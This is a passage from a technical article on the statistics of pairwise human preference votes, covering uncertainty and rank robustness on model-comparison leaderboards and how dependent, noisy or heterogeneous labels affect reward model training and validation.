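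Some of their findings could remain significant even with much larger standard errors. In the model with five formatting features, one standard deviation more bold text goes with 19% higher odds of winning (interval 16% to 22%). The standard error would have to be more than six times as large for this result to lose significance. For emoji, the estimate is 3.5% (interval 1.5% to 5.4%), and a standard error 1.8 times as large would make it insignificant. Prolific users with strong opinions about emoji could plausibly increase the standard error that much.

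### From scores to ranks

Chiang and colleagues ranked each model at one plus the number of models whose entire interval lay above its own. They made the intervals wide enough to hold for all models at once, so that the rule would rarely rank any model worse than its true position. If the intervals are too narrow because they ignore dependence, this protection fails and the leaderboard shows differences in rank that might not appear with another group of voters.

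A difference between two scores also needs its own standard error, which depends on their covariance. Cattelan's university scores are all relative to Stockholm, so an error in Stockholm's results shifts all of them together. The scores for St. Gallen and Milan have standard errors of 0.043 and 0.044. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of their difference would be 0.062, but it is about 0.043. A site can't easily publish every covariance. Cattelan recommends *quasi-standard errors*, one number per option, chosen so that for any two options their squares add up to approximately the variance of the difference. For these two universities they are 0.030 and 0.031. An analyst could calculate them from a clustered variance in the same way.

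CoArena computes a band of likely ranks by drawing each rating independently from a normal distribution and sorting the results. Ignoring the covariances between ratings makes the bands narrower in Kovuru and Jannu's own example, although they say it makes them wider and therefore safer. They center the ratings on the average of all systems, so if one rating is too high, the others tend to be too low. From their vote counts, the gap between the top two systems has a standard error of about 0.29, but independent draws imply 0.27. Independent draws therefore give the leader about a 97% probability of being ahead of the runner-up, when it should be about 96%. The error is small, but it makes the ranking look more certain than it is, and drawing all the ratings jointly, with their covariances, easily avoids it.

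### How few votes can change the leader

Huang and colleagues asked how many votes they would have to remove to change the order of the top models. They estimated each vote's effect on the gap between two models, removed the votes that did most to keep the leading model ahead, and refitted the scores. These effects are the same quantities that are squared and summed in the sandwich variance estimator, except that here each vote counts separately. Refitting confirms every reversal they report, though a smaller set of votes might sometimes be enough.

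| Collection | Voters | Votes removed to change the leader | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | Language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
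| MT-bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

On Chatbot Arena, removing three votes also changed which models were in the top five. In the two votes that decided first place, one version of GPT-4 lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets affect the ranking most because they have a low probability under the statistical model. Huang and colleagues used GPT-5.1 as a judge, and it rated both votes as atypical of what users would prefer. This rating is a weak reason to discard the votes, since a search for the most influential votes will select upsets whether or not anything is wrong with them.

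Two votes could change the order only because the two versions of GPT-4 were practically tied. An upset shifts a system's score by roughly the square of the score's standard error. If the standard error is 0.05, one upset shifts the score by 0.0025 and two shift it by 0.005, a tenth of a standard error. Any reasonable interval would have shown the tie, so the result is mainly a warning against reading a leaderboard's order without its intervals. Intervals don't remove the problem entirely. Huang and colleagues also found arenas where the ranking based on bootstrap intervals had a single leader, but that system lost its sole lead after they removed a small fraction of the votes.

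They suggest that MT-bench is more robust because experts judged carefully designed questions. But it also has only six models, and a wider gap between the top two would also make the ranking more robust. Its 3,355 human votes cover only 80 questions, or about 42 votes per question, so removing two or three questions would remove about as many votes as it took to change the leader. Those would not be the votes that affect the ranking most, but robustness to removing individual votes doesn't show how much the ranking depends on the choice of questions.

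An analyst worried about dependence should therefore remove whole raters or whole items. In the example with three systems, leaving out voter 1, one of 184 voters, lowers A's lead over C by about a third, from 0.405 to 0.268.

### When one score per system is not enough

Clustering corrects the uncertainty of the scores, but not a statistical model that predicts the wrong win rates. Bakshi and colleagues found such an error in votes between related language models. On Chatbot Arena, Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 non-tied votes, but the two models' results against shared opponents imply a win rate of only 60.3%. If the direct votes were independent, the standard error of their win rate would be about half a percentage point. Even if dependence tripled that, the 4.4-point difference would be hard to attribute to chance.

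Raters' correlated tastes could explain this. Two versions of one model share most of the traits that people like or dislike, so personal tastes largely cancel when a rater compares them. The remaining difference then decides more votes than the scores suggest. Bakshi and colleagues multiply the score difference by a factor k:

log-odds that i beats j = k (θ_i − θ_j).

They set k to 1 for unrelated models and estimate it for three kinds of related pair. The estimates depend on what happens to ties:

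| Pair | k without ties | 95% interval | k with ties as half wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.20 to 1.76 | 1.19 |
| Sizes within one generation | 1.26 | 1.14 to 1.34 | 1.10 |
| Other models from one lab | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.19 | 1.06 |

The intervals come from resampling whole families of models. Resampling voters gave narrower intervals, so repeat voters are unlikely to have produced the pattern. A smaller release of Arena votes from 2025 shows an effect in the same direction. The cause is less certain, because Bakshi and colleagues can't tell whether each voter judges similar answers more sharply or voters differ in tastes that favor or penalize both models in a family alike.

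A sandwich variance remains valid in large samples when the Bradley-Terry model is wrong, as Chiang and colleagues note, provided that it also accounts for the dependence between votes. But it measures the uncertainty in the best-fitting scores, which may not give the right odds for a particular pair. Clustering by rater would widen the interval around the predicted 60.3% for the two Llama models without moving it towards 64.7%, and more votes would narrow it around the wrong value. The best-fitting scores also depend on how often each pair meets, so Chiang and colleagues reweighted the votes to give every pair equal importance.

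Dependence between votes and a wrong model can both make win rates scatter more widely around the fitted values, so it is hard to tell from the scatter alone which is responsible. In the main log, the variance of win rates around the fitted values was 1.71 times what independent votes would produce. If shared raters and prompts caused all of the excess, standard errors that assume independence would need to be about 31% larger. If wrong predictions for some pairs caused it, the remedy would be a better model.

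The error hardly affects the order of the leaderboard. About 89% of votes compare unrelated models, and a correction with separate terms for related pairs moved no model by more than 8 points on the site's rating scale, where a 400-point gap means odds of ten to one. No two sibling models changed order. The correction improved predictions on held-out votes, mostly by predicting ties better. When Bakshi and colleagues applied it unchanged to newer models, they couldn't establish that it improved the predicted odds of winning.

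A developer who wants to know whether a new version is better than the old one should therefore compare them directly. In Bakshi and colleagues' simulations, about 260 direct votes were enough to estimate the win rate to within 3 percentage points, while predictions from votes against other opponents stayed 2.5 points off no matter how many votes were used. The figure of 260 applies to independent votes, so a developer whose raters each cast several votes needs more.

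## Training a reward model on dependent labels

Unlike a leaderboard, which gives each system one score, a reward model has to score responses that nobody has voted on. Dependence between votes therefore affects what the model learns as well as how certain its scores are. The most closely related votes in a training set are usually comparisons from a single ranking.

### Many pairs from one ranking

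*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. To collect comparisons faster, OpenAI asked raters to rank between 4 and 9 responses to each prompt. A ranking of K responses yields K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so 4 responses give 6 pairs and 9 give 36.

"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" (Ouyang et al., 2022) reports that shuffling the pairs from all prompts into one dataset made the reward model overfit in a single pass, meaning that it learned details of the training data that didn't help with new data. Keeping all of a prompt's pairs together as one element of a training batch and averaging their losses stopped the overfitting, and the paper reports much better accuracy on validation data.

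When a rater ranks nine responses, each response appears in eight pairs, and the top-ranked response wins all eight. Shuffling spreads these pairs over the training pass, so the same text may appear in eight separate updates. After a few of them, the network can reduce its loss on the remaining pairs by recognising the top-ranked response, without learning why the rater liked it. Ouyang and colleagues note that their reward model tends to overfit after one pass, so repeating a response within the pass has the same effect as training for too long.

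With all 36 pairs in one batch element, the network scores each response once. The update then pushes the score of response k up or down in proportion to

(actual wins − expected wins) / 36, where expected wins = Σ_j σ(r_k − r_j)

and the sum runs over the other eight responses. These are the same extra wins that determined the leaderboard scores. Each response gets one push based on its whole record, and the computer has to process only nine responses instead of a pair at a time.

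Averaging also reduces a prompt's total influence on the network, so the experiment changed two things at once. Without averaging, a prompt with nine responses contributes six times as many terms to the loss as one with four. Training on one random pair per prompt would show how much of the improvement comes from using each text less often and how much comes from combining the pairs in one update.

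The 36 pairs from a ranking of nine responses are still dependent after grouping, so they carry less information than 36 independent votes. Suppose the nine responses are equally good, so that every ranking is equally likely. A response's number of wins is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 8, which has a variance of 6.67, compared with 2 for eight independent votes. For K equally good responses, the ratio of the two variances is (K + 1)/3, and the same ratio applies to the variance of every estimated score difference. The 36 pairs therefore carry as much information as 36/3.33, or about 11, independent votes, and the 6 pairs from a ranking of four carry as much as 3.6.

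### Pairwise loss or full-ranking likelihood

A developer can model a ranking as a whole instead of splitting it into pairs, usually with the *Plackett-Luce model*, which extends the Bradley-Terry model to rankings. It treats the rater as choosing the best of all K responses, then the best of those that remain, and so on. At each step, the probability of choosing a response with score r is proportional to e^r.

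If three responses have scores of 1, 0 and −1, the first comes top with probability 2.72/(2.72 + 1 + 0.37) = 0.67, and the second then beats the third with probability 0.73. The ranking in score order therefore has probability 0.67 × 0.73 = 0.49. The pairwise loss instead multiplies the three Bradley-Terry probabilities, which gives 0.47. The numbers are close, but the pairwise calculation also gives a total probability of 13% to two circular results that no ranking can produce. Either the first response beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first, or all three outcomes are reversed.

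The pairwise loss still leads to the right scores in large samples. Under the Plackett-Luce model, the probability that one response ranks above another follows the Bradley-Terry formula, whatever other responses are in the ranking. The model for each pair is therefore correct, and only the assumption that the pairs are independent is wrong. Cattelan's pairwise likelihood for student preferences uses the same idea.

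Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that the pairwise and full-ranking methods both converge to the true parameters, and that the full-ranking method has smaller variance in large samples. Their variance formula for the pairwise method is the sandwich formula from the previous section, with each ranking as a cluster. In simulations with 10 to 500 rankings, the full-ranking method had smaller errors as the sample grew, and its advantage was larger with nine responses per ranking than with four.

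For equally good responses, the two variance formulas can be compared by hand. The pairwise variance is larger by the factor

4(K + 1)(K − h) / (3K(K − 1)), where h = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K.

The pairwise method would need 6% more rankings for four responses, and 14% more for nine, to match the precision of the full-ranking likelihood. This gain in precision is small, but it requires almost no extra computing because both methods use the same K scores.

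Zhu and colleagues' finite-sample bounds seem to favor the pairwise method, because only the bound for full rankings grows with K, in proportion to K². They attribute that growth to a loose proof. Their results also assume that the reward is a linear function of fixed features, as it would be if the developer trained only the network's last layer. They further assume that raters follow the Plackett-Luce model, which excludes a rater who chooses the best response carefully and orders the rest at random. The pairwise method makes a weaker assumption, because only the probability for each pair has to be correct.

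Neither method accounts for dependence between rankings. If one rater ranks responses to 500 prompts and always puts short answers first, the full-ranking likelihood still treats the 500 rankings as independent.

### When the validation labels are already in the training data

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy on held-out votes. If they choose these votes by drawing pairs at random, many of the responses in them will also be in the training data. A rater who ranks response 1 above 2, and 2 above 3, has also ranked 1 above 3, so if the first two votes are in the training data, they imply the third.

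Suppose each prompt has nine ranked responses, and each pair of responses independently has a 10% chance of being held out. A held-out pair's label follows from the training pairs if some response ranks between the two and both of its comparisons with them are in the training set. For any one response between them, the probability that both comparisons are in the training set is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If m responses rank between them, the probability that this is true for at least one is 1 − 0.19^m.

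| Responses between the two | Pairs out of 36 | Probability that the label follows | Expected number of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0% | 0 |
| 1 | 7 | 81% | 5.67 |
| 2 | 6 | 96.4% | 5.78 |
| 3 to 7 | 15 | over 99% | 14.96 |

The last column adds up to 26.41, which is 73% of the 36 pairs. The true share is slightly higher, because a label can also follow from a longer chain of comparisons.

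A reward model can exploit this simply because it gives each response a single number, which makes its predictions transitive. If it has memorised scores that fit the training pairs, it will also get the implied pairs right. A network that memorised the training pairs and guessed on the rest would be about 87% accurate on the validation set but only 50% accurate on new prompts.

Holding out whole prompts prevents the same prompt from appearing in both training and validation. If prompts are themselves related, the developer should hold out whole groups of them. Ouyang and colleagues removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt and split the rest by customer, so that no customer's prompts appeared in both training and validation.

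Splitting by customer doesn't show how well the model predicts people outside the rating team, because the same raters can still vote in both parts. The table shows four ways to split the 1,000 votes in the example with 20 raters and 50 items:

| Held out | Training votes | Validation votes | What the accuracy measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random fifth of the votes | 800 | 200 | Prediction for known raters on known items |
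| 10 items | 800 | 200 | Prediction for known raters on new items |
| 4 raters | 800 | 200 | Prediction for new raters on known items |
| 4 raters and 10 items | 640 | 40 | Prediction for new raters on new items |

When raters share items, holding out only raters doesn't test whether a reward model generalises to new items. In this example, a network that memorised which response most of the 16 training raters preferred on each item would correctly predict the other four raters' votes about two thirds of the time. On new items, it could do no better than always choosing system B, which wins 55% of votes.

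The last split is the most relevant to a model that will score new prompts for people in general, but it leaves few votes for validation. The other 320 votes pair a held-out rater with a training item or a training rater with a held-out item. They must stay out of training, but the developer can use them to measure the second and third kinds of accuracy in the table. Repeating the procedure with different raters and items held out makes better use of the data. The standard error of the accuracy still has to account for shared raters and items.

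### What happens with new raters

The danger of validating a model on the same people who supplied its training data became prominent with datasets in which annotators wrote the examples. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) studied two multiple-choice tests of language understanding, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, and a third test, MNLI, in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. They trained the language model BERT and compared its accuracy on examples by writers who had contributed nothing to the training set with its accuracy on a random split of the same size.

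On OpenBookQA, accuracy fell by 12 to 23 points for all five groups of new writers. On CommonsenseQA, the change ranged from a fall of about 10 points to a gain of 6.5, and results varied greatly between repetitions. On MNLI, the change ranged from a fall of about 5 points to a gain of 2.5.

Geva and colleagues tested whether a fall in accuracy on new writers' examples simply meant that those examples were harder. For each of the five most productive writers in each dataset, they moved 10% to 30% of the writer's examples into the training set while keeping its size constant. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy on the writer's remaining examples quickly rose by 10 to 20 points, which wouldn't have happened if those examples were merely difficult. On MNLI, accuracy hardly changed. They recommended that training and test sets have different annotators.

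This effect should be smaller for preference votes. BERT could often identify the most productive question writers from their questions, since people leave traces of their style in what they write, but a person who only votes writes neither the prompt nor the responses. The network can learn what its raters like on average, but it can't identify who cast a particular vote unless each rater handles a recognisable set of prompts.

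Ouyang and colleagues tested their reward models by dividing their raters into five groups, training on four and predicting the votes of the fifth, with each group held out in turn. Accuracy was 69.6% for the held-out raters, compared with 72.4% for raters in the training set. If the held-out raters also judged different prompts, some of the gap may come from the prompts.

Judging these accuracies requires knowing how well any model could do. Two raters in the training team agreed 72.6% of the time, so a perfect predictor of the majority's choice would be right between 73% of the time (if disagreement is concentrated on some pairs) and 84% (if it is spread evenly over all of them). The model's accuracy fell by 2.8 points on new raters, which may be less than it could still gain by predicting the majority better.

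These raters all worked for the same project, so the test is weak evidence about people recruited elsewhere. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) showed 50 people recruited online 20 pairs each from the test set of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public preference dataset. They agreed with the original labels only 56.1% of the time, so even a reward model that reproduced every original label would have predicted their choices little better than chance. We can't tell from this figure whether the new raters had different tastes from the original ones or whether both groups often chose almost at random.

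### When one rater casts a large share of the votes

The standard training loss averages over votes, so it weights raters by how much they vote. If rater j casts n_j of the n votes and has an average loss of L_j, the total loss is

L = Σ_j (n_j / n) L_j.

Suppose one of 70 raters casts 30% of the votes and the other 69 share the rest equally. As in the planning calculation, the effective number of raters is one divided by the sum of the squared shares:

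1 / (0.30² + 0.70²/69) = 1/0.097, or about 10.

Recruiting more people to share the other 70% would hardly help, because the effective number couldn't exceed 1/0.30², or about 11, however many joined.

Real datasets can be this uneven. Geva and colleagues' figures imply that five of the 132 people behind CommonsenseQA wrote about 70% of its questions. The squares of these five shares alone sum to 0.099, so the effective number of writers is at most about ten.

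To see the effect on a reward model, consider pairs in which one response is longer than the other but otherwise similar. The 69 less active raters choose the longer response 60% of the time, while the most active rater dislikes long answers and chooses it only 10% of the time. In the pooled votes, the longer response wins

0.70 × 60% + 0.30 × 10% = 45%.

The network will learn to score the shorter response higher, although 69 of the 70 raters tend to prefer the longer one. If every rater had equal weight, the longer response would win 59% of comparisons.

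Randomly chosen validation votes would not reveal the problem, because the same person also cast 30% of them. Always choosing the shorter response would match 55% of the validation votes, but only 40% of the votes by the other 69 raters.

### Independent errors and shared errors

The dominant rater's taste changes the recorded choice in 0.30 × (60% − 10%) = 15% of the votes on these pairs. Suppose that all 70 raters have the majority's taste instead, but a software fault reverses 15% of the labels at random. The longer response then wins

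0.85 × 60% + 0.15 × 40% = 57%.

Both collections have the same number of altered votes, but only the dominant rater changes which response wins. In general, if a fault reverses a share s of the labels independently, a true win rate of p becomes

½ + (1 − 2s)(p − ½).

If random errors flip a share s of the votes and s is below one half, every win rate moves closer to 50% but stays on the same side of it. The network can therefore still learn the right order from enough votes. For closely matched responses, each vote carries (1 − 2s)² times as much information as it would without errors, so a developer would need about twice as many votes to make up for 15% random errors. When the errors come from a shared taste for longer responses, more votes in the same proportions wouldn't help, because the longer response would still win 45% of them.

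### Swapping labels on purpose

Wu tested how random label errors affect reward models by reversing 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the 160,800 training labels in HH-RLHF. He trained reward models from two language models of different design, DeBERTa (86 million parameters, five repetitions) and Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters, three repetitions). The 8,552 test pairs kept their original labels. He measured accuracy and the *reward margin*, the score of the preferred response minus that of the other, averaged over the test pairs.

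Accuracy fell slowly, dropping by 0.9 points when Wu reversed 10% of the labels. DeBERTa's accuracy was still above 61% when he reversed 30%. At 50%, where the labels contain no information, accuracy fell to chance. The margin shrank much earlier, halving at 16% reversed labels for DeBERTa and 33% for Gemma 2, according to a curve Wu fitted to the results. He concludes that accuracy is not enough to judge how badly corrupted labels damage a reward model.

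The formula for random errors explains much of this difference. The middle columns of the table follow from the formula, with the equivalent number of votes calculated for closely matched responses. The last column gives Wu's results for how often DeBERTa's preference differed from that of the model trained on the original labels:

| Labels reversed | A win rate of 80% becomes | Equivalent number of unaltered votes | Preferences that changed |
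|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 74% | 103,000 | 11% |
| 30% | 62% | 26,000 | 20% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 44% |

With 30% of the labels reversed, the dataset still has as much information about close comparisons as 26,000 unaltered votes, so it isn't surprising that the network gets most of the order right. The margin estimates the log-odds of winning, and wrong labels bring those odds closer to even, so it has to shrink even if the network learns perfectly. For closely matched responses, the log-odds halve when 25% of the labels are wrong, and for a response that should win 90% of the time, they halve at 19%. So a smaller margin is partly an accurate reflection of noisier votes. This calculation doesn't explain everything, because the figure for Gemma 2 is higher than it predicts.

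The changed preferences are better evidence of damage, though two models trained on the same labels from different random starting points would also rank some pairs differently. Wu also tested using the reward models to select responses. For each of 200 prompts, he generated 64 responses, selected the one each reward model scored highest among up to 64 of them, and scored that selection with the model trained on unaltered labels. The benefit of selection shrank as the share of reversed labels grew, and disappeared at 50%. Each model's own scores for the selected responses kept rising with the number of responses available, as they would under any scoring rule, because the highest of 64 scores is at least as high as the highest of the first 32.

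The number of wrong labels is not enough to predict the damage, even when no rater is involved, because it also matters which labels are wrong. Wu again reversed 30% of the labels, this time choosing either the pairs with the largest margins or those with the smallest. Reversing the small-margin pairs nearly destroyed the signal in both models and changed 40% of DeBERTa's preferences, while reversing the large-margin pairs changed 23%.

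None of these experiments tests what happens when one rater makes the same kind of error repeatedly. Random reversals affect long and short responses equally, whereas a rater with a strong taste shifts all their votes on a certain kind of pair in one direction. Reversing all of one rater's labels wouldn't be a good test either, because if that rater judged a random selection of pairs, the effect on average win rates would be the same as that of random errors. A more informative test would replace 30% of the votes with those of a simulated rater who always picks the shorter response, then measure accuracy separately on pairs where the shorter response is better and pairs where it is worse.

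Wu's results suggest that noisy labels give a simple feature such as length more influence on the reward. The correlation between a response's length and its reward was 0.16 with the original labels and 0.29 with 30% of them reversed. If a dominant rater cares about length, random errors by other raters might make that rater's preference harder to correct, but the experiment doesn't test this combination.

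### Models of inattentive raters

Several papers from 2025 add a measure of each rater's attention to the model of votes. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, consider chatbot users who occasionally see two answers and click on the better one. They assume that user j votes for the first answer with probability

½ + η_j (p − ½),

where p is the share of all people who would prefer that answer, and η_j is the user's attention, between 0 and 1. A user with η_j = 1 votes like a random member of the population, and one with η_j = 0 tosses a coin. This is the formula for random errors again, with 1 − 2s replaced by a separate value for each user.

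The method takes the two answers from different language models, one of which is better, so attentive users should choose the better model's answer more often than careless users do. The calculation alternates between two steps, a procedure known as *expectation-maximization*. The first step estimates how attentive each user probably is, given the current guess about attention in the whole population. The second updates that guess from the estimates for all users.

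Suppose the better model wins 70% of attentive votes, and half of all users are fully attentive while the other half vote at random. A user who chose the better model in 35 of 50 votes has a 98% probability of being attentive, compared with 7% for a user who chose it in 27 of 50. For a user who chose it in 7 of 10 votes, the probability is 69%, which is too uncertain to justify keeping or removing all of that user's votes.

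The votes alone can't determine both users' attention and the difference between the models. If users choose the better model 60% of the time, they could be fully attentive and prefer it 60% of the time, or they could have attention η = 0.2 and always prefer it if fully attentive. Cai and Li therefore assume that the true win rate is known and the same for all users. Under this assumption and some technical conditions, they prove that the procedure recovers the distribution of attention as the numbers of users and votes per user grow. They also report that removing inattentive users' votes improved the language models trained on the remaining data.

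One proposal is that experts could measure the win rate with a few tens of samples, but that seems too few if the models are close. With 50 independent expert votes and a true win rate of 60%, the 95% margin of error is about 14 points, larger than the 10-point advantage that the method relies on.

Assuming a common win rate also rules out differences in taste. A careful user who likes the weaker model's style may choose each model half the time and so appear completely inattentive. Filtering would then remove a minority opinion along with the careless votes. Cai and Li suggest grouping users or taking their prompts into account when the assumption fails, but this helps only if the groups or prompts capture the relevant tastes.

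Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, use a similar model, in which a paid rater judges some pairs carefully and labels the others at random. They argue that comparing raters with experts works poorly because people can legitimately disagree, and they propose checking raters for consistency with themselves instead. If a careful rater always repeated the same choice, a rater with attention η would give the same answer to a repeated question with probability ½ + η²/2, or 82% for η = 0.8. This check doesn't penalize unusual tastes, but it also can't detect raters who follow a lazy rule such as always choosing the longer response. Such a rule produces perfectly consistent votes and the kind of shared error that harms a reward model.

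Inattention may also depend on how hard the choice is. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes a second version in which attention multiplies the difference between the two responses' scores in the Bradley-Terry formula. At an attention level of one half and a score difference of 1, both versions predict that the better response wins about 62% of the time. At a difference of 4, random labelling predicts 74% and the second version 88%, compared with 98% for a fully attentive rater.

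Both versions imply that questions with a clear answer are the most useful for detecting inattention. The paper recommends such "golden questions", provided they look like ordinary ones. In an experiment with paid participants, the golden questions revealed raters' behavior better than the usual survey checks, which instruct people to give a particular answer.

All of these models estimate one number per rater, which measures how random that person's votes are. They don't estimate what the rater likes, so they help with independent errors, but a developer who suspects that raters share tastes needs other methods.

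### What to do, in order

1. **Group related comparisons.** Keep all pairs from one ranking in the same batch element and average their losses, or use the full-ranking likelihood if raters order all the responses carefully. If several people judged the same responses, their votes can go into the same batch element too, so that the network doesn't meet the text repeatedly.

2. **Reweight raters.** Giving every rater the same total weight would let someone with three votes count as much as someone with 300. A compromise is to give a rater with m votes a total weight of m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between two votes by the same person. With 10,000 votes, the most active of the 70 raters casts 3,000 and the others about 101 each. If ρ is 0.05, this rule reduces that rater's share of the weight from 30% to less than 2%. The value of ρ can come from a pilot.

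3. **Cap the number of votes per person.** Reweighting after the collection wastes votes that the developer has already paid for. Limiting the most active rater to 300 votes would leave 7,300 votes but raise the effective number of raters from 10 to 67. The developer could then spend the savings on votes by other people.

4. **Split by prompt and rater.** The split has to come before any training or tuning, since a developer who repeatedly adjusts the model to improve a validation score will eventually fit it to those raters as well. If too few votes remain for new raters on new prompts, it is better to report that accuracy with a wide margin of error than to replace it with the accuracy on a random split.

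5. **Model the rater.** If a known feature such as length divides raters, the developer can train with the score r(x, y) + c_j × length, where c_j is rater j's departure from the average taste for length. A penalty on large values of c_j keeps the estimates for people with few votes close to zero. After training, the developer drops the extra term and uses r alone. This is a simple form of the random tastes in Cattelan's models. It works only if raters with different tastes judge similar prompts. An attention parameter should come after this term, or the model may treat people with unusual tastes as careless.

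## Stating how sure one can be of a learned reward

A developer who has trained a reward model may want an interval around its scores, for example to judge whether one response deserves a higher score than another. An interval describes how far an estimate may lie from the quantity being estimated. When raters disagree, minimizing the usual training loss may estimate a different quantity from the one the developer has in mind, in which case even a correct interval would be for the wrong quantity.

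### What a pooled reward estimates

Suppose each rater votes according to the Bradley-Terry formula, but with a personal reward difference between the two responses. Across raters, these differences are normal with mean μ and standard deviation s. The reward model has no information about who voted, so it fits a single difference to the overall win rate. A common approximation gives

fitted difference ≈ μ / √(1 + 0.35s²).

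With s = 2, the fit shrinks the mean difference to about 0.65 of its size (0.62 by numerical integration for μ = 2). A rater with a difference of exactly 2 chooses the better response 88% of the time, but the population chooses it only 78% of the time.

Raters agree more about some responses than others, so differences between responses shrink by different factors, which can change their order. Suppose all raters value response P at 1.0 above a baseline, while response Q is 1.4 above it on average, with a standard deviation of 2 between raters. If P and Q are compared only with the baseline, P gets a score of 1.0 and Q a score of about 0.86, although Q has the higher average reward. Q would win 56% of direct votes against P, but the fitted scores still put P first if P and Q are compared with each other less than about a quarter as often as each is compared with the baseline.

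With lopsided differences, the fit can get even a single pair the wrong way round. Suppose 60% of raters favour a response by 2 units and 40% oppose it by 5. It wins

0.60 × 88% + 0.40 × 0.7% = 53%

of the votes, so its fitted advantage is +0.12. Its average advantage is 0.60 × 2 − 0.40 × 5 = −0.8.

The pooled fit goes wrong because a vote can't show how strong a preference is once the rater is almost certain to vote one way. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, give an example where 70% of people gain 1 unit from a response and the other 30% lose M units. The pooled fit favours the response however large M is. They also prove that, for normally distributed feature differences and a linear reward, the fit points in the direction of a weighted average of the raters' reward parameters, where each rater's weight is the average variance of their votes. A vote has a variance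 of 0.105 at a reward difference of 2 and 0.0066 at a difference of 5, so raters with stronger preferences get less weight.

Clustering doesn't correct this. Suppose 200 raters each vote on 50 pairs like the one with the 60/40 split, and each rater belongs to the same camp for all 50. Treating the 10,000 votes as independent gives a fitted advantage of 0.12 ± 0.04. Clustering by rater gives 0.12 ± 0.24, which correctly allows for the possibility that another 200 people would produce the opposite majority. But this interval, −0.11 to 0.36, is still far from −0.8, and recruiting more raters would only narrow it around 0.12.

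Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove a general result about such hidden differences. They use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects votes but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity or instructions. With unlimited votes spread evenly over all pairs of responses, the standard fit ranks responses by their *Borda count*, the average probability of beating the other responses. This ranking matches the ranking by average utility (how much raters value each response on average) if raters' deviations from that average are independent and identically distributed across responses and a mild further condition holds. The deviations for P and Q aren't identically distributed, because raters disagree more about Q.

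Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no training method can always recover the order of average utilities from anonymous pairwise votes. For example, the response gets 53% of the votes in the 60/40 population, where its average advantage is −0.8, but it also gets 53% in a population where everyone favours it by 0.12. No number of votes on that pair could distinguish the two populations.

A response's Borda count also depends on which other responses the developer sampled. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) construct an example with two equally large groups of raters and three responses, whose average rewards are 4.5, 5 and 4. When the third response makes up 2% of the sampled responses, the fitted model correctly ranks the second above the first. At 4%, it ranks the first above the second, even with unlimited votes. The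 example concerns direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on votes without a separate reward model, but Shirali and colleagues say that similar conclusions hold for reward models. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the pooled score as the product of an aggregation rule determined by the sampling scheme, the label model and the loss, rather than as a neutral "human preference".

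Average utility isn't automatically the right target. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants. Most users have high incomes and slightly prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students, while a minority badly needs the information. Including it gives higher average utility, but leaving it out gets a higher Borda count. Average utility seems the better guide here, but they warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. In their 2026 survey, Liu and colleagues list average, subgroup, personalised and robust rewards as possible targets and treat the choice between them as the central statistical challenge. A developer should name the target before reporting an interval. The pooled fit is much easier to defend if the target is the win rate against a stated set of responses.

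### What other votes would reveal

Aouad and colleagues keep the anonymous votes and change the loss. Their sign estimator chooses rewards that rank the preferred response higher in as many votes as possible, regardless of the margin. If raters' deviations from the average difference are symmetric about zero, the response with the higher average reward gets most of the votes in every pair, and the estimator recovers the right order. It would rank Q above P. In tests with simulated raters modelled on real people, it reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%. It would still get the 60/40 pair wrong, because the deviations there aren't symmetric. Its proven error bound for linear rewards shrinks with the cube root of the number of votes, so halving the bound takes eight times as many votes instead of the usual four.

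Votes with a rater identifier contain more information. If the raters in the 60/40 example judged the same pair twice without remembering their first choice, they would repeat it 87% of the time, compared with 50% if everyone had the same difference of 0.12. The correlation between one person's votes, which widens the standard error, is therefore also evidence of how much raters differ. Shirali and colleagues use it to approximately correct the training loss when each vote comes with a second one from the same user. *PEBS* (2026), which deals with raters who use a scoring scale differently, similarly points out that a pooled model fits an average rater who corresponds to no individual. It favours *partial pooling*, which estimates a separate adjustment for each rater but pulls it towards the overall average. The penalised taste for length in the previous section works the same way.

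Anonymous pairwise votes also can't show which responses appeal to the same people. Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, prove this for a model in which a person's utilities for n responses follow a joint normal distribution with unknown means and correlations. For example, if the utilities of two long responses and a short one all have the same mean and variance, each response wins half of the votes against each of the others, whatever the correlations. The problem is general because, once the scale and the zero point are fixed, the model has n − 2 more unknown parameters than there are pairwise win rates.

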